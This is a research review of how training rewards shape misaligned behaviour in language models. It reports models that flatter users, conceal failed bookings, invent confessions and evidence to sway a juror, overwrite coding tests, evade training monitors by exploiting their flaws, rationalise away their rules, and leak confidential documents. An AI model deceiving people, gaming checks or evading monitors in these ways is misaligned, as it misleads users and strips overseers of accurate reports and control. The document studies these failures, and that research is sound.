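Williams and colleagues kept training on user ratings but mixed standard safety examples into every round. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy-talk. They did improve the model's test results, lowering its score on the quiz benchmark to 0.06, below the original model's 0.14, and its toxicity score to 0.04. The likely reason is that the safety examples taught the model to behave well in conversations that resembled the benchmarks but didn't cover situations like those in therapy-talk. The model still earned a thumbs up there for encouraging a gambler.

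The second remedy changed the feedback. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini review conversations and discard those with harmful replies before training. They tried versions with a general instruction, a written constitution, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best.

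In booking-assistance, filtering replaced one kind of manipulation with another. In one example, a user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring, and the booking tool returned an error. The original model mentioned a technical problem. The model trained on unfiltered feedback invented ticket details, including a price of $50. The model trained with filtering agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested she try a shorter film before buying a pass. Nothing it said was plainly false, but it hid the failed request and used her doubt to talk her out of booking. The judge often missed such replies, even though it had been told that the user couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

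The objective-centered account explains this well. Filtering removed the reward for lying but not for concealing the error, so the model switched to a form of concealment that was still rewarded.

Therapy-talk is harder to explain this way. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, leaving mainly borderline ones as good examples, yet the trained model still produced clearly harmful replies. The feedback alone doesn't explain how the model went from mild encouragement to something worse. It may have continued a trend in its training data, or it may have become a more indulgent therapist in general, as the persona selection model would suggest. The filtering method also matters, because a model learns nothing directly from a discarded conversation. Discarding harmful replies therefore withdraws their reward without penalizing them.

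### Rewarding a prosecutor for changing a juror's mind

Users in those experiments punished honesty in some way. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward for persuasion that honest arguments could also earn. It uses records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The trained model plays the prosecutor. It receives a fixed list of evidence and has three rounds to persuade a juror, played by a larger language model, that the defendant is guilty. After each round, the juror reports a probability of guilt.

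The researchers trained the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. They used 100 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief from the start to the end of the trial. The researchers prompted the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward did not depend on its honesty.

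A stubborn juror began at a 10% probability of guilt. Qwen3-4B raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards, and Qwen3-8B went from 37 points to 86. The juror ended at about 96% on average with either trained model. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one trial, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, and the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% after the first round. The trained prosecutor then invented a confession, a note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes." It also described surveillance video from a public house, although the case dates from 1913 or earlier.

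The choice of juror also affected how often the model invented evidence. Qwen3-4B did so in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. The starting model was the same, so the difference came from what it took to earn the reward. A skeptical juror has more room to raise its belief and discounts weak arguments, which makes a forged confession more useful.

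The setup also made lying unusually safe. According to the juror's instructions, the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but whatever it revealed was always true. A juror who followed these instructions had no reason to question the note or the video. Real people check claims and lose trust in someone they catch lying, so fabrication would presumably be less effective with them.

After training, both models also invented substantially more claims on two tasks they had not trained on, and Qwen3-8B more than doubled its count. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt ways of improving her energy. The nutrition task resembles the wellness case, but the model is still told to persuade someone. The result therefore shows that fabrication spreads from one persuasion task to another, but not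 that a model would start inventing facts in a conversation where nobody had asked it to persuade.

Wei and colleagues had a language model check each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. Their classification only partly matches manipulation as defined here. Inventing or distorting evidence is clearly manipulation, but "belief coercion" often means telling the juror that the probability of guilt now exceeds 90%, which is pushy but may not mislead anyone. The 31 strategies classed as aligned include time pressure, appeals to fear and guilt, and priming with subtle cues, all of which can exploit a weakness. The checking seems fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on the misaligned strategies in 30 games, although they saw those verdicts first, which may have raised the agreement.

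### Why the model invented evidence when honest arguments also paid

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games with the stubborn juror to find out which strategies the reward favored. Some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better prosecutors, so the researchers subtracted the average effect of each case and of each combination of prompt and model. They then measured whether games that used a given strategy ended with a higher belief in guilt.

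Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts. Several honest strategies were also associated with larger shifts, including logical appeal and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point). A prosecutor could therefore have earned the reward by reasoning well from the real evidence, so something else must help explain why training increased fabrication so much.

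The size of the payoff may still be part of the answer, since fabrication ranked near the top. The correlations can't settle this because they compare games in which a strategy appeared at least once with games in which it didn't, so they don't measure how much one more invented witness increases belief. They also don't establish cause, because a model might fabricate most in games where it was also arguing most forcefully.

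The starting model matters too. Both models invented about one claim per game before training, so the algorithm had many fabrications to reinforce from the first step. By the log-odds formula, a behavior with such a high prior needs only a modest reward advantage to become routine. If the untrained models had almost never invented evidence, the same 100 steps might have produced better arguments instead.

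Honest persuasion is also limited by each case's fixed list of evidence. Once the prosecutor has used every helpful item, it can gain more belief only by arguing better or by inventing something. It can always invent another letter or witness, which would explain why the number of fabrications kept growing even in games that already contained one. This incentive comes from the structure of the task and would be hard to see in the reward formula.

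Wei and colleagues conclude that the reward allowed training to favor whichever rewarded behaviors were easiest to discover and exploit. This explanation involves both the reward, which determines which strategies succeed, and the model's habits, which determine which of those strategies it finds first. Their correlations don't separate the two influences, but their attempts to repair the training come closer to doing so.

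The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize their own fabrications. They took fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models at each stage whether the claims were true. Later fabrications were easier to recognize, but later models were worse at recognizing any given set of claims, and worse still when they answered as the prosecutor. Some of the false evidence may therefore have come from confusion about what was in the record. Such evidence would mislead a juror as much as a deliberate lie and earn the same reward.

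### Repairing the prosecutor's reward

Wei and colleagues first changed the model's starting point and kept the reward the same. One version of the prompt listed every forbidden strategy. Two other versions added clean demonstrations, which are complete games played without any misaligned strategy. The model learned to imitate these games before reinforcement learning. The games came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

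All of these changes reduced misaligned strategies at first, but most of the improvement disappeared once training rewarded only the shift in belief. The models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better, though, than ordinary models at the same stage of training. In another case, a prosecutor that had received the list wrote that it would make no false claims, then presented a threatening letter that didn't exist.

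The researchers then changed the reward by subtracting 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game. A strategy now had to raise the juror's belief by more than 0.3 to be worth using. With the stubborn juror, belief could rise by at most 0.9, so using three kinds would cancel the largest possible gain. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, then Qwen3-8B.

| Preparation | Misaligned strategies before reinforcement learning | Misaligned strategies after 200 steps with penalties | Shift in belief after 200 steps with penalties |
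|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden strategies | down 6.2%, 13.8% | down 56.7%, 55.3% | up 27.3%, 26.0% |
| List and the model's own clean games | down 19.2%, 27.2% | similar to the list alone | similar to the list alone |
| List and clean games from GPT-5.4-mini | down 45.1%, 16.4% | down 72.1%, 60.5% | up 31.0%, 48.5% |

Penalizing the strategies reduced their use much more than forbidding them did, but it also made the prosecutors less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. Without penalties and with the ordinary prompt, training had increased the shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Much of that increase had apparently depended on the penalized strategies.

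The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the evidence, possibly because it counted each kind of strategy only once per game. A prosecutor that invented six witnesses received the same penalty as one that invented a single witness. The model that judged the games during training also judged the final results, so the prosecutors could in principle have learned what this judge overlooks. The human reviewers checked some games from prosecutors trained with penalties, which makes it less likely that the whole improvement came from evading the judge.

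The last row of the table is the most informative about the two accounts. With the same penalty, the models that had first imitated GPT-5.4-mini used fewer misaligned strategies after training and were more persuasive than the models that had only the list. Wei and colleagues think that models trained with the penalty alone explored too few effective honest strategies, and that the demonstrations supplied some. So the starting point made a lasting difference once the reward no longer pushed the models away from it.

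They also tried to fix the models' confusion about evidence by adding a training task on recognizing fabricated claims. The models became nearly perfect at this task but used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Models trained with penalties used far fewer such strategies without getting much better at recognizing fabrications. Ignorance of what was in the record therefore can't have been the main cause of the misaligned strategies.

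### Monitors, and rewards without a long-term payoff

A penalty works only if something detects the bad behavior. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies two kinds of monitors: language models that judge a response, and probes that check a model's internal activity for signs of reward hacking. It tests them on Qwen3-4B in three environments. The model can earn reward through sycophancy in a medical chat, by making up facts in a biography task, and by overwriting the tests for its program in a coding task.

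In the coding task, which measured cheating and did not involve influencing anyone, models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors whose feedback gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing cheating, but models also evaded them more often. Using these lessons, the researchers built monitors for the medical chat and the biographies that reduced the rate of reward hacking across training runs from 70–100% to 0%.

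The medical chat is the closest of these environments to the wellness case. Its result suggests that a developer can cancel the task's reward for flattery, provided that the monitor catches the flattery. The coding results are a reason to test the finished model with a check not used in training. If the monitor used in training detects no flattery, the flattery may be gone or may have become harder to detect.

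Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a different repair in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method gives a model credit for an action's immediate result and for an overseer's approval of the action as a sensible step toward the goal, but not for rewards that the action brings about several steps later. A plan that brings rewards only later, by a route the overseer wouldn't endorse, therefore gets no credit. The paper's experiments cover reward hacking in multi-step tasks and do not measure the manipulation of users.

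Part of the reward in action-advice arrives this way. The chatbot encourages a patient to skip her medication, she feels fine, and she rates the next reply highly. MONA would stop the first reply from earning credit for that later rating. It would help much less in therapy-talk, where the user rewards the harmful reply as soon as she reads it. There the company would need an overseer who disapproves of the reply, and would have to count that disapproval heavily enough to outweigh the user's thumbs up.

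### How much of the manipulation the reward explains

These experiments rule out the strong disposition-centered account for models like the ones tested. A safety-trained chatbot learned to encourage drug use when simulated users rewarded it, and it targeted users by whatever trait predicted the reward, even a favorite color. AI prosecutors that started from the same model used far fewer misaligned strategies when those strategies lost them points. Character training doesn't protect users from a company that trains on their ratings if a few rounds of that training can undo it.

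These experiments are weaker evidence on whether reward matters more than character in general. The researchers varied the reward much more than the starting model, which was likely to make reward look dominant. Their simulated users praised advice to take heroin, and their juror believed every piece of evidence. By contrast, the largest initial effect of the clean demonstrations was a 45% cut in misaligned strategies, which is tiny compared with a drop from once in a hundred replies to once in a million.

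Dispositions also play a part in behavior that no reward covers. In a further test, Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained only on action-advice consistently lied about failed bookings, though it had never been rewarded for that lie. The reward for bad advice had evidently left the model with a broader tendency, which produced the lie in a new setting. This fits Turner's view that reward builds dispositions. It also means that removing a bad reward after training may not be enough, because the habit it created can persist.

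The largest weakness of this evidence is that the people were simulated by language models, whose prompts told them what kind of user or juror to be and largely determined which replies would be rewarded. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases are suggestive, but those platforms may differ from others in many ways, including the people they attract and the characters they give their chatbots.

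The models were also small, at 2 to 27 billion parameters, and it isn't obvious which way size would change the results. A larger model could be better at finding honest arguments that persuade, and so gain less from fabrication. But it could also be better at recognizing which users will reward flattery, and at flattering them in ways a judge misses.

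## Rewarding misconduct in models given a strong character

A company that trains a chatbot on user ratings may find no way to make those ratings favor candor, but it could still try to protect its users by giving the chatbot a strong character beforehand. The experiments that changed the reward provide little evidence about whether this would work, because Williams and colleagues started from a model with only its maker's ordinary safety training. A fairer test would teach a model a constitution, confirm that the model follows it, and then reward the model for doing what the constitution forbids.

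Khursheed, Morris and Roger ran this test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). In some runs they rewarded a model for answering harmful requests, and in others they trained it on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. Neither behavior is manipulation, but they also measured lying under pressure, which comes close to it.

### Teaching the constitution and checking that the model learned it

The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters that reasons in writing before it answers. Their constitution had five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The released model doesn't favor America or the listed cheeses, so it is easy to see whether training instilled these preferences and whether later training weakened or removed them.

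The constitution had three versions, which differed mainly in the reason given for the rules. One gave no reason. In another, the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, the model should avoid harm because the world has to trust American AI.

Character training had three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 25 million tokens of synthetic documents describing an assistant that follows the rules. This is the kind of training that developers do in midtraining, applied here to a finished assistant.
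2. They had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in its instructions and told it to work through the relevant rules first. They discarded answers that broke a rule, along with answers whose reasoning relied on some other policy. They then trained the model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without the constitution in view.
3. They ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another language model judged each answer to questions about the rules. An answer earned 1 if it was helpful and broke no rule, and 0 otherwise. The judge never saw the model's reasoning.

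After these stages, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, they usually gave the reason they had learned. The model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with the America-based version cited benefits to American industry.

Character training worked unevenly on the rules that matter more here. The untreated model, gpt-oss-20b as OpenAI released it, already refused every plainly worded harmful request. When the researchers rewrote the requests in a particular style, it gave seriously harmful answers to 8.1% of them, while the character-trained models did so for at most 1.4%. The character-trained models also gamed the grading less on short writing tasks. But they cheated on one of the two coding benchmarks, and lied under pressure, about as often as the untreated model. An opposing reward can only test a disposition that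 the model has, so the experiment on harmful requests is the better of the two tests.

### Rewarding harmful answers

In this experiment, the model saw each harmful request twice, once in plain wording and once in the recast style. The researchers rewarded full answers to the recast version and penalized full answers to the plain one. They also included borderline and ordinary requests in both forms and rewarded helpful answers to them. They then measured how often the model gave seriously harmful answers to 313 recast requests it had not trained on.

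In a second version, they still rewarded harmful answers to the recast requests but scored answers to all other prompts against the constitution. The table shows the harmful-answer rate in both versions.

| Model | Scoring of the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Mainly helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Mainly helpfulness | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
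| Untreated | Constitution | 8% | 67% | not run |
| Character-trained | Constitution | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 65% |

Character training slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not prevent it. At 60 steps, the character-trained models' rate of harmful answers was 22 percentage points below the untreated model's, but by 120 steps the gap had nearly closed. The opposing reward caused almost all of the increase. When the researchers replaced the recast harmful requests with harmless ones and trained for 60 steps, the rate rose only to about the untreated model's original 8%.

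The results at 60 steps amount to a small crossed design, with character training and the constitution reward as the two factors. Rewarding the constitution lowered the untreated model's rate from 82% to 67%, and the character-trained models' rate from 60% to between 16% and 32%. The difference also holds in log-odds, which fell by about 0.8 for the untreated model and by between 1.2 and 2.1 for the others. A reward that supports the constitution therefore seems to lower the rate more in a model that has already learned it. But even with both protections, the average rate had reached 65% by step 120.

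For these runs too, the log-odds formula predicts that training will multiply the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor from any starting point, if the reward and the effective β are the same. In the untreated model, the odds rose about 51-fold in 60 steps. The same increase would take a model from 1.4%, the highest starting rate among the character-trained models, to 42%. The character-trained models reached 60%, and the prediction was also too low at step 120. Character training therefore protected the models less than its effect on the prior would suggest. In the film-quotation experiment, the formula's prediction was too high.

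Part of this discrepancy may come from averaging. The formula applies to one situation at a time, but the 8% is an average over 313 requests. If the untreated model readily answered a few of them and almost never answered the rest, most requests started well below 8%, and training multiplied their odds by much more than 51. The form of the reward may also have helped the character-trained models catch up. The judge scored how fully an answer met the request, so a partial answer earned partial credit, and a low prior protects less when that happens.

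Another run fits that explanation. Khursheed and colleagues used a different trigger, one that had produced no harmful answers before training. After 150 training steps, the model answered 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and under 1% without it. Finding no bad behavior before training is therefore weak evidence that training won't produce it, at least when the reward gives credit for small steps toward it.

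### Why character training slowed the models down

Something other than the constitution's rule against harm must have caused the delay. Khursheed and colleagues removed that rule from one version of the constitution, removed the harm criteria from the judges, and repeated the whole process. Before the opposing reward, the resulting model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of recast requests, about the same as a model that had learned the rule. After 60 steps of the opposing reward, it gave harmful answers to 58.7%, compared with 55–64% for the models with the rule.

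If the persona selection model is right, learning to be honest and to refuse to game evaluations could make an assistant more scrupulous in general, including about harm. That would support the disposition-centered account. But the second stage also taught the models to stop and consult their rules before answering, and this habit alone might have made them more likely to notice a harmful request and fall back on OpenAI's original safety training. Any training of this length might also have had a similar effect. Putting another copy through the same stages with a constitution that covered only cheese would help separate these explanations.

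The reasons behind the rules made little difference, since the models trained on the three versions were about equally harmful after the opposing reward. Li and colleagues (2026) had found that models were less likely to reinterpret their rules when the specification explained the values behind them, but they tested this with fixed evaluations and did not then reward the models for breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues ran character training only once for each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

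Rules given in a prompt have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that in coding experiments with four other models, telling the model not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. Prompts are a weaker intervention than character training, but the result makes it less likely that the delay is peculiar to gpt-oss-20b.

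### Rewarding cheating on coding tasks

For the other opposing reward, Khursheed and colleagues trained models for 50 steps in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. They measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradicted the task description, so no correct program could pass. They instructed the model to stop and report such tests. The untreated model's cheating rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%.

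The character-trained models also learned to cheat. On the same benchmark, the model with assigned rules reached 52% and the one with America-based rules reached 13%. The researchers do not treat this gap as real, because repeated runs of the same model varied so much, so it is not evidence that deeper reasons protect a model. Ordinary training on bug fixing, where the model could not edit the tests that graded it, left the two models at 0.5% and 6.4%. Most of the cheating therefore came from the opportunity to earn reward by cheating, not from training on code in general.

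The researchers also tried rewarding the models for following the constitution during this training. About a quarter of the text sampled at each step came from constitution questions, some of them about not gaming a metric. This did not reduce cheating on the coding benchmarks. It did seem to help on short writing tasks, where the models gamed the grading 24–26% of the time, compared with 37% when ordinary chat replaced the constitution questions. Rewarding good conduct in conversation apparently reduced gaming on tasks that resembled conversation, but not in the coding environments, where cheating was rewarded.

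Colognese and Ward (2026) studied the same question with a wider range of characters. In a forum post, *Character training can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect*, they gave models characters that favored cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then trained them with a reward they could earn by cheating. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the models that learned to cheat despite an anti-cheating character did more motivated reasoning, arguing toward a conclusion they were already inclined to reach. Colognese and Ward trained a single trait using only supervised examples, while Khursheed and colleagues used several rules and three stages. In both studies, some of the cheating by models trained not to cheat was harder to detect than other models' cheating.

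### Models that argue their way around a rule

Khursheed and colleagues read what their models wrote before giving harmful answers and found a great deal of motivated reasoning. After 120 steps, the character-trained models argued in 92% of these cases that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the untreated model. One model wrote that a weapon was "just a small weapon." Others argued that they could discuss a crime because it was not violent. The untreated model often gave no justification and treated the request as a technical problem to solve.

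So the character-trained models had retained their rules. In about 86% of their harmful answers, the reasoning described the request as harmful or included a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the untreated model. Even among answers where the reasoning raised such a question, the character-trained models interpreted a rule narrowly enough to exclude the request in 72% of cases, compared with 25% for the untreated model.

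The training procedure offers a less dramatic explanation. In the second stage, the models learned to discuss the relevant rules before answering. The opposing reward then depended only on the answer, so training could change the conclusion without removing the discussion. A model that still cites a rule but has learned to answer anyway will tend to produce text that connects the two. That text would look like rationalization even if nothing in the model resembled a struggle between values.

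Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, show that motivated reasoning doesn't require a trained character. They trained the open model Llama 3 8B either to comply with harmful requests or to prefer one side of a harmless choice, such as a safe option over a risky one. After training, they put a constitution in the prompt that told the model to do the opposite. With more training, the models disobeyed the constitution more often and their reasoning grew more motivated in every setting. In one example, a model trained to play safe was told to seek the highest possible payoff. It chose the safe option and claimed that the certainty of a modest result was the highest potential reward.

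Howe and Carroll's measurement shows the trend in motivated reasoning better than its level. In one setting, the model still followed the constitution almost 60% of the time after the first round of training, yet the language model used as a rater classed only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine. The prompt for the harmless choices also asked the model which answer it thought was correct before it considered the constitution, and they found that this order increased motivated reasoning. Still, their results suggest that motivated reasoning arises because a model with a trained habit and a rule against it will often keep the habit and reinterpret the rule, even when the stakes are trivial.

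Reasoning about the rules had some influence on what the models did. Khursheed and colleagues took models after 60 steps of training on the opposing reward and started their reasoning for them, either with a sentence about checking the constitution or with an opening that only restated the problem. The outcome differed in 677 of 3,458 pairs of responses, and in 524 of those the model refused only after the constitution sentence, for a net gain of about 11 refusals per hundred pairs. Putting the whole constitution in the instructions also helped in every run, but most of the effect of the opposing reward remained.

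Motivated reasoning could still be useful to developers. If a model in training starts to argue that its rules don't cover the case at hand, developers reading the logs could take this as a sign that they are rewarding something the rules forbid.

### What survived outside the rewarded behavior

The character-trained models kept more of their training in situations that the opposing reward didn't cover. In the short writing tasks, each prompt includes grading criteria that suggest a way to game it. For example, a thank-you note might earn points for every phrase like "grateful." Even after being trained to cheat at coding, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the untreated model did after the same coding training.

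The researchers also measured lying, which is closer to manipulation, using factual questions from a benchmark that pressures the model to tell someone something it believes is false. Learning to answer harmful requests made the untreated model lie more often but hardly affected the character-trained models. Character training by itself had not made those models more honest, but it seems to have kept the later training from making them less honest. The protection was weaker after training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The lying rate of the model with assigned rules rose from 18.6% to 29.4%, but ordinary bug-fixing training also raised it to 25.2%, so much of the increase did not depend on rewarding cheating.

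Other traits held up less well. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often eroded, even under rewards that did not oppose it. After learning to answer harmful requests, every model also took more harmful actions in simulated office tasks, such as leaking confidential documents. A comparison run without the opposing reward took fewer such actions, so the damage from that reward did spread to these tasks to some extent despite the character training.

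Refusals of plainly worded harmful requests also continued, but the training penalized answers to those requests, so both accounts predict this. The refusals are therefore not evidence that character limited the effect of the reward.

### Training toward good traits before harmful fine-tuning

A study from OpenAI found better results from character training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mixture with conversations in which the model earned reward for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model trained on the normal mixture alone, with the same amount of compute. The model with trait training scored higher on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and beneficial behavior, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage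 points higher.

One of those evaluations covers conversations in which a user may come to rely on the model emotionally in an unhealthy way. It is directly relevant to manipulation because a chatbot that encourages such reliance exploits a weakness, much as the wellness chatbot does. The trait-trained model scored a perfect 1.000, and the comparison model scored 0.825.

The model also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health even when the researchers limited the added conversations to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Khursheed and colleagues saw no such benefit when they mixed constitution questions into coding training. One obvious difference is that all their coding environments left room for cheating, so the reward directly opposed what the questions taught. The models and training methods also differed, so the comparison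 is only suggestive.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the good behavior. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on the trait-trained model than on the compute-matched one. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice. The trait-trained model resisted this training somewhat on health questions and much more on everything else.

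Two things weaken the evidence from the fine-tuning result. Khursheed and colleagues describe the comparison model as compute-matched, but Jagadeesh and colleagues write on OpenAI's alignment blog that it had not undergone any reinforcement learning. The resistance might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits, and the researchers say that further work is needed to separate the two. Fine-tuning on bad advice also differs from training with an opposing reward, because the model learns to imitate harmful answers that someone else supplies. Its reluctance to produce such answers therefore cannot keep them out of the training data.

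Even so, in both studies, character training offered limited resistance on the behavior that later training targeted and more on other behavior.

### How each account explains the results

At 120 steps, models that had learned a constitution and could still cite it gave harmful answers nearly as often as a model that had never seen it. A defender of the objective-centered account can point to this result, because under the strong disposition-centered account such answers should have stayed rare.

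The reward weakened the character itself, rather than merely outweighing it. Before training with the opposing reward, the untreated model scored at least 1.8 units of log-odds above the character-trained models. The gap fell to about 1.1 after 60 steps and to between 0.1 and 0.7 after 120. The figures at 120 steps may exaggerate the convergence, because some requests may never lead to an answer that the judge rates as seriously harmful, which would push the models' scores together near the top of the range. The narrowing at 60 steps is harder to explain this way.

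The delay could still matter a great deal in practice. In this training, a quarter of the prompts rewarded the model for giving a harmful answer. In a commercial training run, rewards for misconduct would more likely be accidental and affect a small fraction of prompts. A delay of some dozens of steps here might then correspond to a much longer one, and the run might end before the model lost its trained character. But this argument assumes that character training in general caused the delay, and the control without the harm rule leaves the cause uncertain.

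The behavior that survived gives the disposition-centered account better support. The untreated and character-trained models received the same opposing reward, and that training rewarded neither of them for lying under pressure or padding a thank-you note. They still did both at different rates. The current reward can't explain that difference, so it must come from what the models learned earlier. But some of that earlier learning also came from a reward, since the third stage of character training rewarded following the constitution. An advocate of the objective-centered account could fairly say that this earlier reward produced the behavior that the later one failed to remove.

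The comparison also depends on the size of the two interventions. Character training lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by roughly 2 to 3 units, while 60 steps of the opposing reward raised them by about 4 in the untreated model. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights at every stage, on one model of one size, and they call their reward for harmful answers very contrived. A developer that shapes a model's character throughout its training might lower the log-odds much more. It is unknown whether that would lengthen the delay in proportion, because the gap between the models here did not stay constant.

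None of these studies rewarded manipulation in a model trained not to manipulate people. Resistance to manipulation might weaken sooner than refusal did. Serious harm is fairly easy to recognize, and the models still generated reasons why their rules didn't cover it. A rule against manipulation has vaguer edges, because tact and encouragement can look much like flattery. The wellness chatbot could reason that praising a user's judgment was simply kind, and flattery probably starts from a much higher rate than 1.4%. But the user ratings would reward manipulation less strongly than compliance was rewarded by a judge told to score nothing else, since many users value candid advice.

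## Clean rewards after training on stories of misaligned AI

Khursheed and colleagues taught a model good rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. Researchers have also tried the reverse, giving a model a bad prior and then training it with a reward that does not reinforce bad behavior. If the strong objective-centered account is right, this model should end up behaving about as well as one without the bad prior.

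In these experiments the bad prior comes from documents, mostly stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or cheat. The tests cover many kinds of misaligned behavior, only some of which involve influencing a person.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most documents that discussed AI removed. Other models were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one set of these documents and badly in the other, and both sets explained why it rejected the alternative.

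The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action was always one that would help an AI achieve its goals, almost whatever they were. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The questions cover sycophancy, deception, power seeking and deliberate underperformance, and the main results combine all of these topics.

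Most of the synthetic documents closely resembled the test. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, so that they could test whether the effect extended to questions without matching documents.

All the models then went through the same post-training. They first learned to imitate about two million example conversations, then trained on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents, when the prompt told them they were an AI.

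| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
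| Aligned documents at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The documents had a large effect before post-training, especially when they came late in training. They also affected results on questions without matching documents, where late misaligned documents raised the rate from about 40% to between 60% and 68%.

After post-training, the models that had read misaligned documents late were still worse than the ordinary model, by 6 to 11 percentage points depending on the prompt. The benefit of aligned documents was larger and lasted regardless of when the model had read them. The model that read misaligned documents throughout pretraining, however, ended up much better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behavior early may make it easier for post-training to target. They trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences could be chance.

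### How much of the prior survived

The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, so they barely covered the deception and power seeking in the test questions.

The gaps between the models shrank during post-training, although the log-odds formula implies that identical training should leave them unchanged. Models trained on misaligned documents in midtraining differed from those trained on aligned documents by about 3.5 units of log-odds before post-training and about 1.2 afterwards. The gap also shrank by 60 to 70% when the documents were spread throughout training or came at the very end.

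The formula describes reinforcement learning, but much of this post-training was imitation. Models that imitate the same two million conversations will tend to become more alike even if none of them involves an AI plotting against its developers. This convergence is therefore weak evidence about whether a reward that neither favors nor penalizes a bad disposition would remove it.

In a purer test of silent training, Tice and colleagues trained the post-trained models further on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, with nothing aimed at safety. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same. This training was again imitation, without any reward, but the result shows that a lot of unrelated training can leave such a prior in place.

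The documents' effect on personality tests was less durable, and post-training removed most of it. The questionnaire covered Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain. Before post-training, the model trained on aligned documents scored lower on this trait than both the ordinary model and the model trained on misaligned documents. Machiavellianism is the trait on the questionnaire closest to manipulation, but a multiple-choice answer about how an AI would respond is weak evidence of how the model treats a person in conversation.

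### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI's March 2026 post *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI systems (about 340 million tokens), another trained on the same number of documents about misaligned ones, and a third skipped this stage.

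All three models then learned to reason through supervised training, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from checking answers automatically. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. Afterward, the three models were about equally capable.

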